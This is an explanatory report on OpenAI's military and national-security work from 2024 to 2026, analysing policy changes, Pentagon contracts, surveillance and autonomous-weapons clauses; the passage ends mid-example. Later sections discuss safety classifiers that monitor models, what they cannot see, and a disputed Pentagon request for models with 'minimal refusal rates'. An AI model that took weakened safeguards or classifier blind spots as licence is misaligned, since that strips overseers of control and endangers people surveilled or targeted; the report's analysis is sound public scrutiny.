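# The debate over OpenAI's military and national-security work

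## From a ban on military use to Pentagon contracts, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, banned military use of its models until January 2024. By 2026 it was supplying the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) on both unclassified and classified networks. Critics accuse the company of abandoning its mission to benefit all of humanity. They also fear that its work will contribute to mass surveillance, an arms race, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Defenders answer that democracies need the best AI for their security. Much of the debate is about what OpenAI originally promised.

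### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. On an early version of its website, it said its mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ensure that the benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It had 60 full-time researchers and engineers at the time. When it later created a commercial arm, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors, it said it would merge with a like-minded organisation, even at the investors' expense, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise.

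OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the fullest statement of its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and promises not to enable uses of AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for "adequate safety precautions". If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

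OpenAI had put its ban on military use in its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. The company can change this policy at will. The Charter does not mention military use, weapons or war.

### The rewrite of January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version removed the words "military and warfare". It told customers not to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, but The Intercept noticed and reported it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The changelog entry for that day, in a later version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), records only that the company had made the rules "clearer" and added "more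 service-specific guidance".

| Version of the policy | Rule on weapons | Rule on military or national-security use |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" use |
| From 10 January 2024 | No use to "develop or use weapons" | Ban deleted |
| From 29 October 2025 | No weapons "development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included | Allowed only with OpenAI's "review and approval" |

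OpenAI first said it had made the change for readability. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but he said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. OpenAI later gave the more specific reason that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson quoted in Naval Technology's *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools for national security* said it "was not clear" that the old wording allowed such work.

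That explains why OpenAI wanted a change but hardly explains this one, since a narrow exception for cyber defence would have settled the DARPA question. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, called the timing notable "given the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza". She also found the new language vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, saw "weapons" as a narrower term than "warfare", so that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not help to develop a weapon, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous, because command-and-control systems are part of what makes a weapon work. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the new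 text put compliance with the law ahead of safety, and pointed out that much of warfare is lawful.

### Pentagon access through Microsoft

The ban had been weaker in practice than on paper. In June 2023, seven months before it ended, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to US agencies that used its Azure Government cloud (Microsoft, *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*). An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon body that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023).

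Wired reported on the matter again in March 2026, citing unnamed sources who said the Pentagon had tested the models through Azure in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson told Wired that the service had become available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms of service, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. If those terms governed the sale, OpenAI's ban did not apply to the customer. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon gained access. The central claim is well supported by a named Pentagon office at the time and by Microsoft's later confirmation, but none of these reports describes use in combat.

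Resale of OpenAI's models continued after the ban ended and moved closer to military operations. In August 2024 Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir agreed to offer services including GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military and national* (2024). The next month US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on that continent, justified buying Microsoft's Azure services without competition partly because they included "OpenAI tools". The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) describes the deal, worth less than $15 million, as the first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's products by a combatant command. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft. The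 reply was accurate about the contract, but it also showed how little the public could learn from OpenAI's own rules about where its models went.

### The national-security statement and the Anduril partnership

On 24 October 2024 the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI published its own position the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that supporting American and allied work on AI was "essential to our mission", provided that the work upheld democratic values. Its examples of suitable work were scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising, and studying and reducing civilian harm. OpenAI repeated that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Its Product Policy and National Security teams would examine each proposed use against those policies and a set of values. The company had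 replaced a flat ban with its own case-by-case judgment.

Six weeks later, on 4 December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes drones and military command systems. They aimed to improve Anduril's counter-drone systems, which, as Quartz reported, "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". The partners would explore how models such as GPT-4o and o1 could quickly combine urgent data and reduce human operators' workload, and they would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats. In the press release from Anduril (2024), OpenAI said it wanted to protect US military personnel and help the national-security community use the technology responsibly.

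Some staff objected on internal forums the day the news came out. They asked for more transparency and doubted that anyone could confine the technology to defence against drones, according to messages reviewed by the Washington Post and summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. Some asked how OpenAI would stop its use against manned targets. Software that fuses sensor data and ranks threats can serve attack as well as defence, and the partnership was an early case of what Suchman had described, a model contributing to a weapon system without being the weapon. However, shooting down an incoming drone is among the most defensive kinds of military work, and the published description mentioned helping operators but not replacing them.

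### OpenAI for Government and the 2025 contract

In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which R&D World describes as a version of ChatGPT tailored to US government agencies. On 16 June it introduced OpenAI for Government, a single programme covering ChatGPT Gov and its existing federal work, including projects with the national laboratories, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The programme's first new partnership was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

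OpenAI and the Pentagon described this contract differently. OpenAI (2025) described administrative uses: better access to health care for service members and their families, easier analysis of purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". All uses had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025), promised prototypes for national-security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work. Neither description was false, but OpenAI's announcement did not say that the contract covered warfighting.

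Published accounts date the deal to either June or July 2025. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award on 16 June, and the procurement database HigherGov lists it under that month. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The July announcement probably repeated OpenAI's June contract alongside three new ones, since both OpenAI awards came from the same office and had the same ceiling. OpenAI's total should therefore not be read as $400 million.

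The Pentagon initially committed only about $1.9 million, roughly one per cent of the $200 million ceiling, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. A separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, according to Jack Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*.

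More than 400 pages of contract papers, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and described in 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, show what the Pentagon was buying from OpenAI and the three other companies. The core was a set of prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from warfighting and intelligence to logistics. Around these sat a continuing exchange of knowledge:

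- The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on model performance and likely developments.
- Company engineers and policy experts would join officials in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations that participants talk or play through.
- The companies would supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", that is, predictions of the dangers that their own next models might bring.

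Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected specifically to the forecasting. She said a company that assesses the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Pentagon's request is understandable, though, since developers know before anyone else what their next models can do. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, concluded more broadly that the companies had announced "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to work on "autonomous systems". The contract language she cites lists autonomous systems, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as an area for refining models. But the term also covers unarmed machines and software, so the language is not evidence that OpenAI agreed to build an autonomous weapon.

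A disputed clause in a later version of OpenAI's contract, which The Intercept also obtained, provides for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed a document accepting an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans says that the released text was a draft, and that the company rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) notes that its reporters had asked for final documents only and that nothing they received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed the text as the executed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon had not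 supplied the correct version when the article appeared. OpenAI's own account implies that the military asked for a model that rarely refuses, but whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply it cannot be settled until the signed text is public.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

Three days after that signature, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform for some three million military and civilian staff. The listed tasks were all unclassified and included summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and writing reports. Semafor reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon wanted the technology for "all lawful uses", which meant that OpenAI could add no restrictions of its own. OpenAI accepted the phrase in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which described safeguards built into the models and the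 platform as "supporting all lawful uses". This announcement did not mention OpenAI's usage policies, although the June 2025 announcement had made every use subject to them.

The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. It handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the models on this platform for combat, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), though the Pentagon is developing other AI for classified networks and warfighting. GenAI.mil had attracted 1.7 million users by then, nearly all of whom must have come for its other models. Even on this platform, paperwork and operations overlap. Before ChatGPT was added, nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete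 operations order for an exercise. They took six weeks, while the Pentagon says such an order usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

### Did OpenAI drift from its mission?

The charge of mission drift combines three claims that need different evidence: that OpenAI withdrew a public promise, that it widened the permitted uses step by step, and that it broke its Charter.

OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare" until January 2024, when the company deleted those words without saying so. In OpenAI's defence, a usage policy sets rules for customers and does not promise to keep them permanently, and the company kept its rule against weapons. But the public had no other statement on military use to rely on. In April 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* that the company would be "transparent about when, how,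 and why our operating principles change", a standard the 2024 rewrite would not have met.

The widening is also well documented, though it was uneven. OpenAI started with cyber defence for DARPA, then moved on to counter-drone systems and prototypes for warfighting. It kept a right of review until 2026, and its October 2025 policy even extended the weapons rule to procurement. The larger change came in February 2026, when OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil and, weeks later, signed an agreement for classified networks. OpenAI says that its signed agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Even so, the default had reversed from forbidding military use in 2023 to allowing it by 2026 unless a specific limit applied. These documents record what OpenAI permits and contain much less about what soldiers and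 analysts have done with the models.

A breach of the Charter is harder to show. Critics rely on the Charter's duty to humanity as a whole. An army serves one country, sometimes by killing people from another, and giving it better tools may concentrate power in a single state and encourage rivals to race. The Charter's commitment to avoid harmful uses covers "AI or AGI", so it applies even before AGI arrives. OpenAI replies that AI can strengthen or undermine democratic values, and that its benefits will spread widely only if democracies lead. On this view, helping democracies deter attacks and prevent wars serves the mission directly, and working inside government lets OpenAI shape how officials use the technology. Altman also states in his principles that AI companies alone should not make the key decisions about AI, which supports leaving military decisions to an elected government.

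That reply is a serious answer to the claim about the Charter, which forbids harm to humanity and undue concentration of power but does not forbid work for armies. The Charter's passage on racing concerns the last stage of AGI development and does not bar a supplier from helping one state compete with another. The reply does not rebut the other two claims, because a company that abandons a promise for good reasons has still abandoned it. To prove a breach of the Charter, critics would need to identify a specific use that harmed humanity or unduly concentrated power, but the government has blacked out the descriptions of what it added to the contract after 2025.

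## The February 2026 agreement for classified networks

OpenAI negotiated its agreement for classified networks in a few days, while the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were breaking down. On 26 February 2026 Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI, like Anthropic, opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He still wanted a deal, and proposed a contract covering all uses except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The next day, because Anthropic would not drop its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier as a security threat. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal.

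The contract's wording explains much of why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the limits it had just rejected from another company. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three red lines and includes some extracts from the contract. The red lines have no exceptions, but the matching clauses all depend on what law or Pentagon policy already requires.

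| OpenAI's red line | Contract text published on 28 February |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with" listed surveillance authorities |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of other major decisions where those same rules "require approval by a human decisionmaker" |

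OpenAI's example of a high-stakes automated decision is a "social credit" system, which scores citizens on their behaviour. The published clause would keep the model from taking over such scoring, but only if an existing rule required a human to approve it.

### What "all lawful purposes" allows

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. Jessica Tillipman, who specialises in government procurement law at George Washington University, found in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that the extract gives OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use. Anthropic had wanted two exceptions that would apply even to uses the government considered legal.

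Restating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI generally could not sue to defend other people's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, but Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the company could treat an unlawful search as a breach of its own agreement. However, Tillipman also argues that the government interprets the law first and often alone, and that a contractor's remedy may come months or years after the disputed use.

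Pentagon officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance, and that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government uses AI for national security. That objection is strongest where Congress or the courts have settled the law. They have settled little of the law on military AI, so "lawful" often means what the Pentagon's own lawyers and policies permit.

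### The weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the most important of those policies for the weapons clause. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must pass realistic tests. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them.

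The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that US policy prohibits developing or using them. The directive also does not require a person to approve each strike. The agency's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

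The senior review also has gaps. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms at all.

The contract protects against autonomous use only where policy "requires human control". The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the "human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive from manual human control of the weapon. On that reading, the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon under its directive without triggering OpenAI's clause. The contract's next sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but does not forbid its use in them.

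One piece of evidence in OpenAI's favor is a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS, reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". If the Pentagon treated that as binding policy, the clause would have real force. However, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator once activated, and it provides a route for approving such weapons. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

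### Does the contract fix today's rules?

According to OpenAI, the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if the rules later change.

The published text offers limited support for this. Only the reference to Directive 3000.09, which introduces the sentence about testing, includes a version date (25 January 2023). The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clause cites "applicable" directives and "other applicable law". The year in a name such as the National Security Act of 1947 identifies the statute but does not exclude later amendments.

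Tillipman thinks the dated reference suggests a fixed version of the directive, though the unpublished parts of the contract would have to confirm this. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, is more sceptical. Its writers are not lawyers, but they consulted a national-security law expert who doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships has said that the company meant the law as it stood at signing, but a court would look mainly to what both parties agreed. Judging by the published text, OpenAI's claim is plausible for weapons testing but unproven for everything else.

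In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Hegseth can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but must notify the defence committees within 30 days.

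### The backlash and the amendment of 2 March

Public anger centred on surveillance. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Anthropic's Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he told employees on 2 March, in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had been trying to calm the dispute, but the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

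Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She considered the haste, which Altman had conceded, a failure of governance serious enough to resign over.

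The amendment has two sentences. In the first, the parties agree, "consistent with applicable laws", that the Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this restriction prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

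### An example: profiles from purchased location data

Suppose a military command buys a month of phone-location records from a data broker and asks the model to build a profile of each phone's owner that includes their home, workplace and place of worship.

US Special Operations Command has already bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, as Laperruque (2026) recounts in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. If only one per cent of the users were American, the data would cover nearly a million Americans. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national-security chief, told an X user that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* disputes this, citing a declassified 2022 report that describes such collection by the government, including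 the Pentagon.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that buying the data is currently lawful. But the legal position is not secure. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them.

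The 28 February text would probably have allowed the command's request. The clause covered only "private information", which Axios interpreted as leaving location, browsing and financial data from brokers unprotected. Even if the records counted as private, the contract barred only "unconstrained" monitoring, and a stated foreign-intelligence purpose and an internal approval procedure might have counted as sufficient constraints.

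The amended text changes the answer in the clearest case, where the command wants the profiles in order to watch Americans. It would then be deliberately using commercially acquired information to track them, which an ordinary reader would call a breach.

The command might search for foreign suspects in data that also includes Americans. Intelligence lawyers call it incidental collection when an agency expects to gather Americans' information but does not target them. If the model profiles every phone in the data, the command can argue that it did not profile the Americans "intentionally" and that the profiling was not "deliberate" monitoring. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

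If an analyst later searched the stored profiles for a particular American, the search would be deliberate. But the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not querying data it already holds. OpenAI's best argument that the search would be forbidden is that the amendment refers to the "use" of purchased data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would count building dossiers from commercial data as surveillance. The Intercept notes that he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

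OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction, given the NSA's history of mass collection. The exclusion would not cover Special Operations Command, which is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency. Laperruque also asks whether an excluded agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its searches. OpenAI has not published the contract language behind the exclusion, and Carson does not believe it exists.

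The exclusion also leaves OpenAI close to the NSA's work. Poulson points out that OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command was active when the company announced the exclusion. OpenAI board member Paul Nakasone once led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Cyber Command is a separate organisation from the NSA, so the contract does not violate the exclusion as worded.

### The technical safeguards

OpenAI rests much of its case on controls outside the contract's wording. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and can terminate the agreement if the government breaks it. It claimed that these measures together gave the agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. That comparison is doubtful because, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's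 classified deployment already had monitoring classifiers, engineers on hand, and explicit contractual red lines.

Cloud-only deployment excludes weapons that must operate where communications fail, because a model in a data centre could not reach them. Being able to operate in those conditions is one expected advantage of autonomous weapons. OpenAI makes the broader claim that any fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, AI in the cloud could steer a weapon over a data link, as a human pilot steers a drone remotely.

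A model can also contribute to a strike by sorting intelligence and by suggesting and ranking targets for an officer to approve. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System, on classified networks. OpenAI's red line concerns "directing" autonomous weapons, so target lists for human approval would not cross it. That approval may involve little scrutiny. Laperruque gives the example of Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing targets generated by AI.

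The safety stack may be a stronger limit, because it can block a request before any harm occurs. It includes training the model to refuse some requests. It also includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor larger ones and can stop particular actions. Tillipman (2026) argues in a law-school paper that this control might constrain the Pentagon more than the terms Anthropic sought. But a classifier can use only the information it receives. In the location example, it might detect a request for profiles but have no information about where the data came from, whether its subjects were American or why the analyst wanted them.

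It is also unclear whether OpenAI can run its safety stack as it likes. The published text does not specify whether "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's discretion prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

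The June memorandum calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Material modifications would also need approval, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. If the Pentagon wrote such terms into OpenAI's contract, it could object to a new classifier that blocked something soldiers had been doing. OpenAI's promised ability to keep updating its classifiers would then depend on the government's consent.

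The right to terminate is the weakest of the four safeguards because OpenAI must first discover a violation, and by then the Pentagon has already used the model. Contract papers released later describe the classified deployment as an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement, which the Pentagon awarded as an "other transaction", a flexible type of contract outside the usual procurement rules. The standard process for contract disputes does not automatically apply to these agreements, so OpenAI has only the termination rights it negotiated, which it has not published. The military might also refuse to give up a system it relied on. Tillipman cites a report that officials would use "government powers" to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

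### The contract papers released in September 2026

The documents The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit are most relevant to the promise of cleared staff. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They could notice misuse there, but the disclosed wording gives them a support role. Altman had told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

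The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government has completely blacked out. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section. This is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour, since the company apparently secured some oversight terms. The public cannot tell whether those terms let OpenAI inspect how the military uses its models or only describe how the Pentagon will supervise itself.

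The disputed request for models with "minimal refusal rates" bears directly on the safety stack. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the wording became binding. A Pentagon spokesperson told The Intercept that the phrase is not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The amendment of 27 February has a section on testing and refining the same "Mission Models", but the government redacted the section's entire text.

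Heidy Khlaaf read "minimal refusal" as probably meaning "little or no safeguards on the model". The phrase could also have a milder meaning, since a military model would have to answer many legitimate questions that the public ChatGPT declines. The contract papers do not describe the requests that the Pentagon wanted the model to accept. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off", but the section one would check for this is redacted. After withdrawing the confirmation of the disputed text, the government's lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date. As of early December 2026, the executed contract appears not to have been released.

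## The July 2026 principles and the case for arming democracies with AI

Altman had conceded that OpenAI rushed the February agreement. The company consulted more widely over its National Security Principles, which it published on 8 July 2026. They apply to all its national-security and law-enforcement partnerships, including its existing work for the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division under President Obama, helped guide the process and gave his independent judgment. OpenAI also held listening sessions across the company and involved staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It did not publish Kris's conclusions or what staff had asked for with the principles, so outsiders cannot tell how much either changed the text.

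### The argument

OpenAI's case for supplying governments rests on three premises:

1. Adversaries will use powerful AI without similar commitments to rights, accountability or the rule of law.
2. Democracies that lack it will lose ground. The balance of power could shift against them, and their officials would understand too little about AI to govern it.
3. Accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. Neither unaccountable regimes nor "a small group of private actors" should.

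OpenAI concludes that it should work with the United States and its allies, within limits. It accepts that powerful AI "in the hands of any government" risks concentrating power, and it offers to help courts, auditors and lawmakers keep up. This case is more careful than the one in its earlier paper on OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments. The guiding principles in that paper included commitments to "extend and maintain our technology leadership" and to build a coalition around "U.S.-built democratic AI".

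The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, had argued the second premise more forcefully in 2021. The commission warned in its final report that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own. Its vice chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense. The commission was more independent than OpenAI but still had a stake in the question, since executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, put the official view more simply in June 2026, saying that those who defend the country "deserve the best, most secure and most reliable AI in the world", as quoted in The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

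The commission's point about speed is hard to answer for missile defence and cyber defence, where a person may be too slow. It is weaker for work that leaves hours or days to think, such as choosing targets for a planned campaign. The principles also warn of democracies being "denied access" to advanced AI, but if one company refused, the Pentagon would still have access as long as other suppliers were willing. The argument supports democracies having military AI, but OpenAI's conclusion that it should provide it also requires showing that its models are much better than the alternatives, or that its involvement makes their use safer.

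### February's red line and July's wording

When OpenAI announced the principles, it repeated its February restriction, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", and called it "consistent" with them. However, the principles do not contain this ban. They exclude systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" only if those systems lack "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". OpenAI adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but that people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration.

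The principles do not rule out targeting as a category, although systems that automate substantial parts of it need "heightened scrutiny". They do not rule out offensive operations either. OpenAI reasons that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose. This is fair, and it was already true of the counter-drone software the company worked on with Anduril. But in October 2024 OpenAI still said that nobody could use its technology to harm people. It now accepts that protecting the public can involve force, and leaves the decision to use it to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law.

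OpenAI's word "consistent" is accurate in a narrow sense, because a contract can be stricter than a company's general rules without contradicting them. But the principles permit some of what the red line forbids, so if OpenAI and the Pentagon dropped the red line from a future contract, OpenAI would not necessarily breach its principles. OpenAI describes the principles as "an evolution in our approach", driven by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats.

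The clause actually in the contract, however, bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". The July text does not depend on existing rules in this way, so OpenAI could refuse a use that the Pentagon's own policy allowed if it thought the human judgment was only nominal. The wording also has a longer history than the February red lines suggest. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in national security "without appropriate human review". The July principles extend that kind of qualified rule to the use of force.

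The principles are stricter than the contract on some aspects of surveillance and vaguer on others. They add objections to using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, or to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. But unlike the March amendment, they do not mention commercially acquired data. They oppose "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection and analysis, and an agency could argue that neither term applies to a data purchase its lawyers had approved.

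Much will depend on how OpenAI applies these words. It plans to build a body of "case law" from its decisions on particular opportunities and to share those precedents with the company as far as secrecy allows, but it does not promise to make them public. Courts publish their rulings partly so that people can check whether similar cases are treated alike, and the public would be unable to check this for OpenAI's decisions.

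### An example: a drone swarm

Suppose a commander orders a swarm of drones to destroy mobile missile launchers within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. Software then picks the individual launchers, and the drones attack without further approval from the commander.

This is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced at the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to forbid attacks of this kind. In ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Brad Carson and two co-signatories ask the House and Senate armed services committees to require that a person approve each attack and have enough time and information for "genuine judgment", as ARI quotes the letter.

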